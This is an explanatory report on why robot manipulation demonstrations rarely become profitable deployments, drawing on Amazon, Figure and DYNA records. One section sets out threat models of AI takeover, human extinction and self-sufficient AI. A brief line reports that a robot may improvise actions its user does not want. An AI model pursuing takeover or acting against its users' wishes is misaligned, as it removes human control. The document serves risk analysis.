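# Why robotic manipulation demonstrations rarely become profitable deployments, and what that means for AI threat models

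## What is robotic manipulation, and why does it matter to AI threat models?

Robotic manipulation is the use of robots to handle objects, such as by grasping, moving, inserting or folding them. Factories have used robots for narrow manipulation tasks since the 1960s. More recently, engineers have taken on the harder problem of building robots that learn from examples and can then cope with objects and positions that nobody programmed in advance. Companies have released many videos of such robots at work, but far fewer of the robots earn money. This gap matters outside robotics because many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe include steps in which a person or machine has to build, carry, mix or repair something.

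One task exists both as a film and as a job: loading sheet metal at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot is Figure 02, a humanoid from the American company Figure. BimmerLife's *Humanoid Robot Figure 02 Flexes Upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024) describes the film, in which the robot fits metal parts onto a pin less than a centimetre wide, at a rate of up to 1,000 placements a day. (When BMW Group reported on its first trial of the robot, it added that there were no Figure robots at the plant at that point.)

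In 2025 the same model of robot did the task on a working production line. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, it worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. In each 84-second cycle, it had 37 seconds to load three parts onto a welding fixture, each within 5 millimetres of the right place. Figure's targets were to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and for no one to have to pause or reset the robot. Over 11 months (ten, by BMW Group's count), it loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running. The robot's forearm was the component that failed most often.

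Figure reports its targets and totals, but not the accuracy it achieved or how often people intervened. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, but 1,250 hours is enough time for about 53,000 cycles of 84 seconds. Waiting for the line could explain the difference, or slow or failed loads could.

A film of a robot completing a task usually doesn't show how many attempts it took. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household tasks as a challenge, and within four months, sooner than he expected, the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. But the robot succeeded on only 52% of attempts, as Understanding AI (2026) reported, and it took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. Viewers can also easily miss that a film has been sped up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found films of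 bedroom-tidying robots running at up to ten times real speed. It also judged that many demonstrations depend on a narrow choice of objects and on frequent resets, in which a person puts everything back in its starting position.

Sometimes a person is controlling the robot. Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks to guests at a company event in October 2024, apparently under the remote control of hired operators, according to Understanding AI. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises viewers to doubt that a robot is acting alone unless its makers explicitly say it is.

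Robot videos are supposed to be short and selective, so leaving things out isn't necessarily dishonest. In *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video*, Ackerman recommends showing one to three minutes of the most interesting material. Ackerman also asks roboticists to state in the video any help the robot gets, and suggests ending with about 15 seconds of things going wrong.

### Terms

A *demonstration* shows what a robot can do under conditions its makers choose. A *deployment* is the use of a robot for real work at a customer's or owner's site, and a *pilot* is a limited trial of a deployment.

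*Actuation* means producing physical effects in the world through motors, machines or other devices, and is a much broader category than manipulation. A motorised valve in a waterworks performs actuation, but people wouldn't normally call it a robot. ISO (2021), the field's international vocabulary standard, defines a robot as a programmed, actuated mechanism with some degree of *autonomy*, meaning the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention".

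*Teleoperation* is the remote control of a robot by a person. A draft revision of the standard, ISO (2025), classifies a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. Under that wording, the arms that served Tesla's drinks would not have counted as robots while they were teleoperated.

Many commercial deployments fall between full autonomy and full teleoperation. The robot works alone until it gets stuck, and then a person steps in, on site or remotely. This is called an *intervention*. For example, Weave, a Californian startup, sells a laundry-folding robot for about $8,000. *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the robot takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry and that remote staff correct its mistakes as they happen. Another startup, Ultra, packs online orders in warehouses with robots that run Physical Intelligence's software.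 Physical Intelligence (2026) shows one of these robots working a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, the robot would need human help for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

The *success rate* is the share of attempts at a defined task that the robot completes, so it depends on how the task is defined. Figure counted a cycle as a success only if all three parts were in place, a stricter test than counting parts one by one. Success rate and interventions measure different things. A ten-hour shift fits roughly 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot could fail about four of them and still meet a 99% target. A target of zero interventions allows no human help, so to meet both targets the robot would have to recover from its own misses.

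*Transfer* is the ability to perform a learned task with objects or in places that were not part of training. A single video provides little evidence of it. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave Ars Technica the example of a robot that may manage to pour one glass of wine but may not be able to pour from any bottle into any glass, anywhere. Epoch AI considers transfer the main bottleneck between demonstrations and useful work, and its rule is to assume a demonstration involves no transfer unless the makers explicitly show it.

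### Three kinds of robot

The BMW line used two very different kinds of robot. Figure 02 placed the metal, and then six-axis industrial arms welded it. Such an arm is a *programmed factory robot*. An engineer specifies the motion, a fixture holds the part in exactly the right place, and the arm repeats the motion thousands of times. Most of the world's industrial robots are of this kind. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. The fact that robots already build cars is therefore weak evidence that a robot could do an unfamiliar job in an unprepared room.

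*Mobile robots* carry things from place to place. Amazon's Proteus moves loads of up to 400 kilograms around warehouses, and other machines take supplies around hospitals. Their main problem is navigation, which tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. Epoch AI notes that a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

Another kind is the *learning robot that handles varied objects*, such as Figure 02 or the laundry folder. These objects differ from one another, and they move, bend or slip when the robot touches them. A bag of crisps, for example, responds differently from a pillow. In a dance routine, the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." A humanoid's backflip is therefore weak evidence of how well it can handle objects.

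It's hard to tell what kind of robot something is from its shape. Some learning robots are a pair of arms bolted to a table, and others combine wheels with arms. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained to Ars Technica that people who see a human-shaped robot dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer can, and that some startups exploit this assumption when they raise money.

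### A yardstick for progress

Calling a task "possible for robots" covers everything from one lucky take to years of service. Epoch AI sorts tasks into five stages instead.

| Stage | What it means | A task Epoch AI placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task, and core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings | Assembling IKEA furniture |
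| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints, far from practical use | Connecting cables inside a PC case |
| Validated in lab | Robots show most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Folding basic laundry |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope | Delivering food |
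| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality | Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility |

The scale rates tasks as Epoch AI defines them, so some placements can look harsh. "Basic laundry" includes T-shirts, trousers, sheets and sweaters, so it stays in the lab column even though one company's robots have folded more than 200,000 towels for paying clients. The placements also go out of date quickly, though the stages remain valid. For example, Epoch AI's examples of general AI models are Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

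The top stage requires proven economic value, which makes the BMW job hard to place. Figure 02 did real work on a production line for months, but Figure's account contains no costs. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* describes current humanoid deployments, including Figure's, as closer to targeted pilots than to production-scale use. That seems right on the published evidence.

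### From camera image to motor command

Unlike a programmed arm, which follows a stored path, a learning robot has to produce a new path each time. The software that does this is now usually a *robot foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular robots and tasks.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common three-layer arrangement for humanoids. Suppose the instruction is to put the milk in the fridge. The top layer is a vision-language model, the type of model behind chatbots that accept pictures. It uses the camera images and the instruction to identify the carton and the fridge, and works out that the door has to open first. The middle layer, a vision-language-action model, outputs numbers instead of words, typically the positions that the joints should reach over the next moment and how far the gripper should close. The bottom layer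 is a fast controller that converts those targets into coordinated movement of the motors and, if the robot has legs, keeps it upright. The loop then repeats with new camera images, so the model has a chance to respond if the carton slips.

In one variant, Huh and colleagues themselves dropped the middle layer. Their system lets a general-purpose model, GPT Astra, call on a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a spot, picking something up or opening a drawer, and reports the outcome of each to the model. A small Unitree humanoid using this system tidied a kitchen it had never been in, without any training specific to that kitchen. Progress in general AI can therefore improve a robot's planning fairly directly, although the robot's grasp is presumably still only as good as the picking skill in the library. According to Epoch AI, other developers derive actions from models that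 generate video, or train on huge numbers of simulated robots.

Training usually has two stages. The first uses broad data, such as images and text from the internet, video, simulation, or recordings from many robots. The second uses human demonstrations of the task. An operator guides the robot through the motions while cameras capture the scene and the system logs the movements, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) explains. The recording pairs the camera images at each moment with the movement the operator had the robot make. Training adjusts the model until the movement it outputs for those images is close to the recorded one.

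The amount of demonstration a robot needs varies widely by task and model. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, about eight hours' worth, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI. Google DeepMind needed far more to teach a robot to lace shoes. Epoch AI reports that it used 2,000 demonstrations for an easy version, which the robot completed 70% of the time, and 3,000 for a messy version, which it completed 40% of the time. Broad data can replace some of these demonstrations. In a test by BMW and the Swiss startup mimic robotics, workers wore cameras that recorded nearly 77 hours of footage. After learning from industrial video, the model needed two hours of guided demonstrations to complete the last stage of a task with soft foam parts in 31 of 40 trials, MoveTheNeedle.news reports. In August 2026, the startup Generalist announced a model that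 can complete a new task after a single demonstration.

Work at customers' sites also supplies training data. Physical Intelligence reports that when it added Weave's laundry recordings to the broad first stage of training, interventions per load fell by half and runs of missed grasps fell by 42%. A deployment that still relies on human helpers can therefore help reduce the need for them later.

### Threat models

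A *threat model* describes how a harm could come about, step by step, and what each step requires. For example, to start a pandemic deliberately with an AI's help, someone would have to choose or design a pathogen, get the materials, grow the pathogen and release it. An AI could do much of the design purely as information work. The later steps require physical work, which a person could do instead of a robot controlled by the AI.

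Discussions of AI catastrophe often conflate three outcomes that differ in what they physically require. *AI takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. *Extinction* means that every human dies, which could happen without a takeover. For example, a pathogen might kill everyone, including the people who keep the power stations running, and the AI systems would then stop too. *Large-scale harm* covers events that kill or impoverish very many people while humanity survives and still governs itself. A long failure of a national power grid could be one.

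How much robots matter depends largely on whether people survive. A takeover that leaves people alive also leaves a workforce, which might go on mining, building and repairing out of ignorance, for pay or under threat. An AI that killed everyone would lose that workforce. To keep running without people, it would have to be what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls *self-sufficient AI*: AI systems and infrastructure that could maintain and reproduce themselves if every human died. Large-scale harm may not need robots. An attacker who breaks into a power grid's control system can operate the switches and breakers already there, which requires actuation but not manipulation.

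If AI cannot yet act reliably on the physical world, threat models need to distinguish the dangers this removes, those it delays, and those it leaves unchanged. A danger is unchanged if none of its steps needs a robot, or if people or existing machines could do the physical work. If a step does need capable robots, the danger is delayed for as long as such robots are unavailable. Concluding that a danger has been removed requires a further argument, either that robots will never be good enough or that something else will have prevented the danger by the time they are.

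## Which manipulation robots have been put to work, and what became of them?

Some manipulation robots have worked in warehouses for years, and their owners are buying more. Companies have yet to offer products for most of the tasks in popular videos, so robots' ability to do those tasks profitably remains untested.

### Epoch AI's survey, task by task

Epoch AI's 2026 survey, which introduced the five stages described above, rated 14 tasks. Of the eleven that involve manipulation, only one had reached production and none was in a pilot. All three navigation tasks were in pilots or production.

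| Task | Stage | Strongest evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan picks and stows products; Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes | Freedom to move around the building |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | A Figure humanoid sorted for an uncut hour with about 95% accuracy | Speed (it was four times slower than a worker) and other types of package |
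| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use on mixed clothing |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | A Physical Intelligence robot put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes | Success on the first try |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | A robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each | Flexible cables in a cramped case |
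| Inserting small objects | Significant limits in lab | Robots have turned keys, put earphones in their case and laced shoes | Any object absent from training |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | A Figure humanoid loaded a dishwasher and started it | Cutlery, and a whole kitchen from start to finish |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | A Unitree humanoid poured from a watering can | Aim (some of the water hit leaves and the floor) |
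| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | A one-armed robot from Loki Robotics carried a bag out of a building by lift | Removing the bag from its bin and closing it |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Zippy's robotic arms cook meat for professional chefs | Peeling and cutting, which people had done beforehand |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot at Berkeley positioned one type of plank | Screws, which a person drove in |

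The single production rating is open to question. Epoch AI's definition of the task requires more than 99% reliability, but Vulcan completed only about 91% of the picks it attempted in early 2025. Amazon still officially classed it as a beta product a year before the survey. Stretch is better evidence for the rating, since anyone can buy one.

Epoch AI rated cables low because it defined the task as wiring up a PC, where space is tight and the robot can't see much. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, has humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, and it claims 99% reliability at human speed. Those connectors sit on flexible cables that twist and sag, which makes them notoriously difficult for robots to handle. A company can therefore have good reason to buy robots for an easy version of a task while the general version remains far off.

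Stages also don't show how much work a robot would do. Epoch AI doesn't consider speed the main bottleneck, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But at a quarter of a worker's pace, Figure's package sorter would need 20 hours to sort what a person sorts in five.

For many of the other demonstrations, it's hard to think of a buyer. A robot that can open one particular lock competes with a machine built only for that job, and Epoch AI expects the purpose-built machine to win. The learning robot has an advantage only if it can also open other locks. In a home, where objects and their positions change daily, no equivalent purpose-built machine exists, so the robot competes mainly with the labour of the owner or a hired cleaner.

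People disagree about how much factories would gain from better robot hands. Some think manufacturers have already divided their work into narrow tasks for fixed machines and thinking tasks for people, leaving few jobs limited by dexterity. Others think cheaper, more general robots would suit smaller firms that can't justify a custom assembly line. BMW's Spartanburg plant offers a little evidence against the first view, because even on a line where industrial arms did the welding, there was a loading job that no fixed machine was doing.

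### What has changed since the survey

Laundry has probably moved up a stage, since Weave now sells its folding robot to households. But Epoch AI rates only robots that act without human control, and Weave's robot still relies on remote staff. Ultra's packing robots also belong at roughly the pilot stage.

The underlying models have improved as well. The startup Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks, against about 64% for its previous model (Robotics and Automation News, April 2026). The company also says that GEN-1 works up to three times faster and needs only about an hour of data from a given robot to learn a new task. Generalist believes this makes a broad range of applications commercially viable, though it concedes that GEN-1 can't do every task. But a 99% success rate on tasks the company selected doesn't establish that customers will pay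 for those applications.

General-purpose models have also begun to control robots directly. *HomeBody*'s kitchen-tidying humanoid relied on a library of ready-made skills. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), GPT-6 Astra instead uses camera images to choose where the gripper should go and when it should close, one motion at a time. Astra completed manipulation tasks on real robots this way without task-specific training. This weakens the survey's observation that robots needed task-specific data to do their best on hard tasks. But it's still laboratory work, so it doesn't move a task into the top two stages.

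The survey also described commercially deployed tasks as simple ones for which purpose-built systems already work well. The software is becoming less specialized, however. Ambi Robotics, which makes sorting robots, has put a foundation model called PRIME-1 into commercial warehouses, where it helps with the still simple work of picking packages and checking quality, according to Food Logistics' *Ambi Robotics Deploys Vertically-Integrated AI Foundation Model for Warehouse Robots*.

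### Amazon: a million robots, a few thousand arms

Amazon is the best test of the premise because it has been buying and building warehouse robots since 2012 and calls itself the world's largest manufacturer and operator of mobile robots. It deployed its millionth robot at a warehouse in Japan in June 2025.

Very few of Amazon's million robots grasp goods. Scott Dresser, the vice president who runs Amazon's robotics business, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that most of the robots move and transport things and that Amazon has deployed only several thousand arms that grasp products or packages, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese article about the interview. If "several thousand" means fewer than 10,000, these arms make up less than 1% of the fleet.

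The mobile robots succeeded because they let Amazon put off solving manipulation. In 2012 it bought Kiva, whose low, flat robots slide under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker. The worker no longer has to walk around the warehouse, but still has to work out how to grasp a book or a bottle of shampoo. A later model, Hercules, can lift about 567 kilograms and has half as many parts as its predecessor, which makes it easier to build and maintain.

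Amazon then started robotic arms on the easiest handling jobs. Robin, which was being tested in 2021 according to InternetUA's *Амазон нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), uses eight suction cups to lift envelopes and boxes off a conveyor and set each one on a mobile robot. Packages arrive in overlapping heaps, so Robin has to choose which to take first. Engineers tried simple rules, such as taking the largest package or the highest one. But a large package may have a small one on top of it, and the highest point in a heap may be the corner of a mostly buried box.

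So the engineers trained a model on records of Robin's earlier grasps. The model estimates how likely each possible grasp is to succeed, and Robin tries the most promising one. In a production test that Amazon published in 2023, each method made about 1.16 million grasps. The best of the older methods succeeded 92.28% of the time and the learned one 93.73%, so the learned method failed almost a fifth less often. By then Robin had handled more than 2 billion packages.

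Sparrow, another arm, has a harder job because it picks up products before they are boxed. At a warehouse in Houston, workers take ordered items out of storage containers, and Sparrow then combines what is left so that full containers go back into storage. Dresser said in the interview that Sparrow now uses foundation models to handle the variety of products. Another robot, Cardinal, stacks packages of up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms) into carts.

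Vulcan reaches directly into the shelving units. Their fabric pockets and elastic bands make them awkward for a robot, and each compartment holds a random mix of products.

Amazon's Vulcan robot pushes items aside to make room for new ones, and takes items out with a suction tool fitted with a camera. Amazon assigns it the rows about eight feet up, which workers need a step ladder to reach, and the rows just above the floor. People handle the middle rows and the more difficult items. When Vulcan can't get an item out, a mobile robot has to carry the whole shelving unit to a person, and these extra trips can add to congestion.

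Vulcan's expansion seems to be running late. Hogg (2025) reported in May that further rollouts in the United States and Germany would come in 2026. Dresser now expects wider use in 2027, although some of the 2026 installations may have gone ahead.

Amazon withdrew another system, Blue Jay, within about four months of announcing it. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's website on 22 October 2025, described it as a system that coordinates several robotic arms. On 25 February 2026, Amazon added a note to the page saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, but that the underlying technology would continue to support employees. The note gives no reason, but the arms may have been unreliable, too expensive, or no better than what Amazon already had. If parts of Blue Jay now run in other robots, it would be too simple to call the project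 a failure.

Amazon is still expanding the rest of its fleet of arms. On its second-quarter 2026 earnings call, it said it expected to more than double the number of arms during the year. In December 2026 it unveiled FAR-1, a multimodal model for robots. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reports that FAR-1 beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on certain visual tasks in Amazon's own tests. Those tests measure how well a model interprets images, so they don't show how well it can pick things up.

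Amazon has a more ambitious plan, Project Tetromino, for "fully automated" delivery stations, the buildings where packages are loaded into vans. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes an internal planning document that Business Insider obtained. The project could use technology from Boxbot, a startup whose storage trays put packages in the right order for loading. Like the Kiva robots, the trays would reduce handling rather than improve the robot's hand.

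So far, robots have changed the work of Amazon's warehouse staff more than they have replaced the staff. The company still employs more than 1.5 million people. BTW Media describes the result as a transfer of work, in which robots remove miles of walking and some lifting but create jobs in maintenance, monitoring and handling exceptions. They can also increase the pace for the people who remain. Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, points out that earlier automation mostly operated away from workers, whereas Amazon's robots work close to them and can set their pace (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*).

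### Robots at other companies

Stretch, from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto conveyor belts, including in warehouses of the clothing company Gap. Epoch AI estimates its price at $300,000 to $500,000 and says it appears to work faster than people. An employee has to bring it to the right container, and then it works alone. Roboticists told Epoch AI that robots in this kind of warehouse job are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. These figures are informed estimates rather than measurements, but they don't come from a company's advertising.

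DYNA Robotics provides the best evidence of sustained work with soft materials. In a 24-hour test, its DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions, at roughly 60% of human speed. That is one napkin about every 100 seconds, which implies that the person used for comparison took about a minute per napkin, so either the fold was difficult or the person worked slowly. The robot's advantage was that it could run all day and night, doing as much in 24 hours as a person would in about 14.

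DYNA then folded towels commercially at a company called Monster Laundry. In three months, it folded the more than 200,000 towels mentioned earlier for ten commercial clients, with a 99% quality acceptance rate. That is over 2,000 towels a day. A single robot would have had to fold one about every 40 seconds without stopping, much faster than in the napkin test, so DYNA probably used several. These jobs are narrower than household laundry because commercial towels and napkins are simple and uniform. DYNA has also shown a later model folding shirts of different fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour.

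Figure's humanoid robot loaded more than 90,000 parts at BMW over 11 months, in one of the longest humanoid deployments for which any data are available. It ran for 1,250 hours in total, about half of the roughly 2,400 hours that ten-hour shifts every weekday would have come to. It may have started with shorter shifts or spent time under repair, but Figure doesn't break the time down. The two companies appear to have continued working together with a newer robot. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites a June 2026 post from Figure about Figure 03 at BMW.

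Tesla's Optimus has been heavily publicized but has done little useful work. In the demonstration that Epoch AI assessed, an Optimus picked up a trash bag, opened the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in. It didn't take the bag out of an indoor bin, close the bag or carry it anywhere, and the demonstration took place in a training warehouse. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not in material use in Tesla's factories. Tesla would be its own first customer, as Amazon was, so difficulty finding a buyer doesn't explain the slow start.

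GXO, an American company that runs warehouses for other firms, has a plan for up to 1,000 humanoids from the Texan startup Apptronik, subject to trials. The plan is not an order for 1,000 robots. Until the trials succeed, it is better evidence of GXO's demand for a working robot than of Apptronik's ability to make one.

Rethink Robotics, founded by Rodney Brooks, launched a two-armed factory robot called Baxter in 2012. It cost about $22,000, a low price for the time, and workers could teach it a task by moving its arms. The company closed in 2018, when it ran short of cash after a planned sale fell through. The failed sale explains the timing of the closure, but not why the robots hadn't earned enough to keep the company going. Baxter also predates robot foundation models, so its fate is weak evidence about the robots of 2026.

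### What the surviving robots have in common

The robots that have stayed in use work in places their owners can arrange to suit them. Packages reach Robin on a conveyor, shelving units are brought to Vulcan, and at BMW a welding fixture marked where each metal part had to go. Because little else varies in these places, the robots can handle objects that vary a great deal, as Amazon's products do. Each robot also repeats a short task. Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, uses eight robotic systems rather than one robot that does eight jobs.

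Someone or something can also take over when the robot fails. *ROSA* (2026), which describes software for running fleets of such robots, calls this arrangement a "robot factory", in which robots carry out known tasks under human supervision and people handle the exceptions. It names Amazon's warehouses and Figure's work at BMW as early versions. In cooking, however, a timing mistake can ruin the meal before anyone steps in.

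A high success rate doesn't distinguish the robots that stayed in use from the rest. Robin missed more than 6% of its grasps and still handled billions of packages, while Figure's package sorter was about 95% accurate and, as far as Epoch AI knew, hadn't gone into service. The two percentages measure different things, but the comparison suggests that what happens after a failure matters as much as how often failures occur.

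Most of the manipulation robots still in use aren't humanoid. Tye Brady of Amazon told the news agency AFP that engineers should start with the problem and let function determine form, rather than start with a humanoid shape (Space Daily, November 2025). Amazon has an interest in defending the robots it already owns, but the humanoids with the best claims to real work, at BMW and CATL, do repetitive factory jobs that don't obviously need legs.

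High volume also helps, because a busy warehouse keeps a slow robot occupied for most of the day and generates records that can be used to improve it, as happened with Robin. But Amazon withdrew Blue Jay even though it presumably had nearly all of these advantages, so they seem to make a lasting deployment possible but not likely.

### How far the companies' figures can be compared

The published percentages can't be ranked because they measure different things. Robin's 93.73% is a share of grasps, and DYNA's 99% is a share of towels that passed a quality check. The 96.4% that Physical Intelligence reported for Ultra's packing robot measures autonomy, which is different from success rate. In DYNA's napkin test, nobody intervened, but a 99.4% success rate over 850 napkins means about five were folded badly.

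Other missing figures matter more for judging whether a robot earns money. DYNA gives a total for towels but not the number of robots, and Figure gives a total for parts but not the number of interventions. None of the results above includes the cost per item handled. Outsiders can seldom fill these gaps. BTW Media points out, for example, that independent comparisons of Amazon's robots are scarce because Amazon is both their developer and their main customer.

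Companies also choose which results to publish. They announce successful trials and may never mention the others again. The end of Blue Jay is on record largely because Amazon had announced the project when it began. Any list of known deployments therefore probably overstates the success rate of pilots.

Comparisons within one company are more trustworthy. Amazon tested Robin's two methods on the same job, with over a million grasps each, so the improvement of 1.45 percentage points is reliable even if the absolute figures wouldn't hold in another warehouse. Generalist's rise from 64% to 99% could be informative in the same way if both models attempted the same tasks under the same conditions.

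Owners' spending is even better evidence. Amazon knows its robots' costs and failure rates, and it plans to more than double its number of robotic arms in a year. That doesn't prove that each arm already pays for itself, because some of the spending is a bet on future improvement, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, quoted in The Robot Report, also wants robots for faster delivery and fewer injuries. But a company that was losing a lot of money on its first few thousand arms would be unlikely to order that many more. For humanoids, the equivalent evidence would be a customer finishing a pilot and then paying for a much larger fleet.

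## Why is a 95% success rate not enough?

A robot that fails 5% of the time soon causes problems in deployment, where it has to complete many steps in a row or repeat one step all day. The same robot can look almost finished in a video.

### Long tasks and long shifts

Suppose a task has n steps, the robot completes each one with probability p, and any failed step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another, the robot completes the whole task with probability p^n.

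| Steps in the task | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |

Clearing a table or loading a dishwasher can easily take ten steps. A robot that is 95% reliable at each step would leave about four jobs in ten unfinished. To finish 99 jobs in 100, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each step.

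Warehouse jobs are often a single step that the robot repeats all day. At 600 picks an hour, a robot with a 95% success rate fails 30 times an hour. At 99% it fails six times an hour, and at 99.9% it fails once every 100 minutes. The failure rate largely determines how many robots one person can look after. Twenty robots would together fail 120 times an hour at 99%, which is too many for one person to handle, but only 12 times an hour at 99.9%.

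### Noticing a mistake and trying again

The formula p^n underestimates how often robots that can correct themselves will succeed. Suppose a robot is 95% reliable per step, always notices when it has failed, and gets one more try with the same odds. Its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes a ten-step task 97.5% of the time instead of 60%. That is a bigger gain than raising the first-try rate from 95% to 99% without retries. But if the robot notices only half of its failures, it completes the task 77% of the time.

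Second tries also tend to have worse odds than first tries, because whatever caused the first miss is often still there. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes how Amazon's Vulcan arm handles failed grasps when taking products out of fabric shelving. A camera on the arm keeps tracking the items while the arm moves. If low suction pressure shows that the tool has a poor grip or has lost the item, the robot plans a new grasp, up to three times. It can also pause and push back a neighbouring item that is about to fall out.

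These corrections raised Vulcan's success rate from 86% to 91%. Without them, 710 of 5,157 picks would have failed, and they rescued 243 of those, or about a third. If a second try had been as likely to work as a first, retrying each of the 710 once would have rescued about 610.

The independence assumption can fail in other ways too. If a robot fails at everything in the 5% of kitchens with bad lighting and never fails elsewhere, it is 95% reliable per step and also completes 95% of its ten-step tasks, because its failures all fall in the same kitchens. But small errors can also build up and make the real success rate lower than p^n. A slightly crooked first fold, for example, may count as a success and still make the next fold harder.

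Robots that learn have become better at recovering from mistakes. When a robot running Generalist's GEN-1 model loses its grip on a washer while sorting car parts, it may put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partway into its slot to turn it, or use its other hand. Generalist says these moves go well beyond the training data, but warns that a robot may also improvise something its user doesn't want.

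### How many attempts does it take to prove a success rate?

A robot with a true failure rate of 14% would still succeed in 20 attempts out of 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). So at 95% confidence, a perfect score over 20 attempts rules out only failure rates above about 14%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter two-sided test, under which the true success rate could be as low as 83.2%, a failure rate of 16.8%.

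If a robot completes a long run of n attempts without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or about 4,700 if one failure occurs.

Comparing two robots also takes many attempts. *Physical AI* calculates that researchers need about 356 attempts with each robot to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. With only 20 attempts each, a difference of that size may just be luck. The survey also describes a method that checks the results as they come in and stops testing once they are clear enough, which reduces the number of attempts by up to 32%.

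A warehouse arm making 600 picks an hour could make 3,000 attempts in five hours. A household robot that folds one load of laundry an hour would need about four months, working day and night, to make as many. This is one reason reliability figures for household tasks tend to be based on little evidence.

Even 3,000 clean attempts may prove less than the formula suggests, because it assumes that the attempts are independent and made under the conditions the robot will later face. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same statistics to simulated control software, meets this requirement by resetting the simulator to a fresh random state before every attempt, which nobody can do with a real warehouse. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials often share a setup or an operator, or follow one another without a break. Five hours of picking from one delivery of boxes shows how the robot handles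 that delivery, but not necessarily how it will handle others.

### Vulcan's picking record

Vulcan's record is unusually useful because Park and colleagues published what happened to every request, including those the robot turned down. Amazon ran Vulcan at one station in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025, for about six hours each weekday. The detailed figures cover the final three months of the trial.

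| What happened to the request | Number | Share of assigned requests |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | 41 | 0.6% |
| No workable plan for moving the elastic bands | 24 | 0.4% |
| Robot tried to move the bands and failed | 93 | 1.4% |
| No workable plan for picking the item | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| Robot tried to extract the item and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Robot extracted the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Total | 6,561 | 100% |

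Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of the 5,157 extractions it attempted, which gives Amazon's headline figure of 90.9%. That figure excludes the 19.4% of requests that Vulcan passed to people because it couldn't find a workable plan for the bands or the item. Vulcan completed 71.5% of all the requests that Amazon assigned to it.

Even that figure covers only requests that had passed a filter. Before Amazon sends a shelving unit to the robot, software checks photographs of the shelf to see whether it can identify the item, whether anything is in the way, whether there is room to move the item out, and whether the suction tool has a surface to grip. Without this filter, planning failed for more than 60% of requests. Park and colleagues say the system can handle up to 80% of customer requests. If that is the share that passes the filter, Vulcan extracted at most 57% of everything customers ordered.

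So the same robot can honestly be reported as 91%, 71% or 57% successful. BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines* points out that engineers need the success rate per attempt to see whether a chosen action works, while the warehouse's managers need the share of assigned requests it completes to see how much work the robot saves them.

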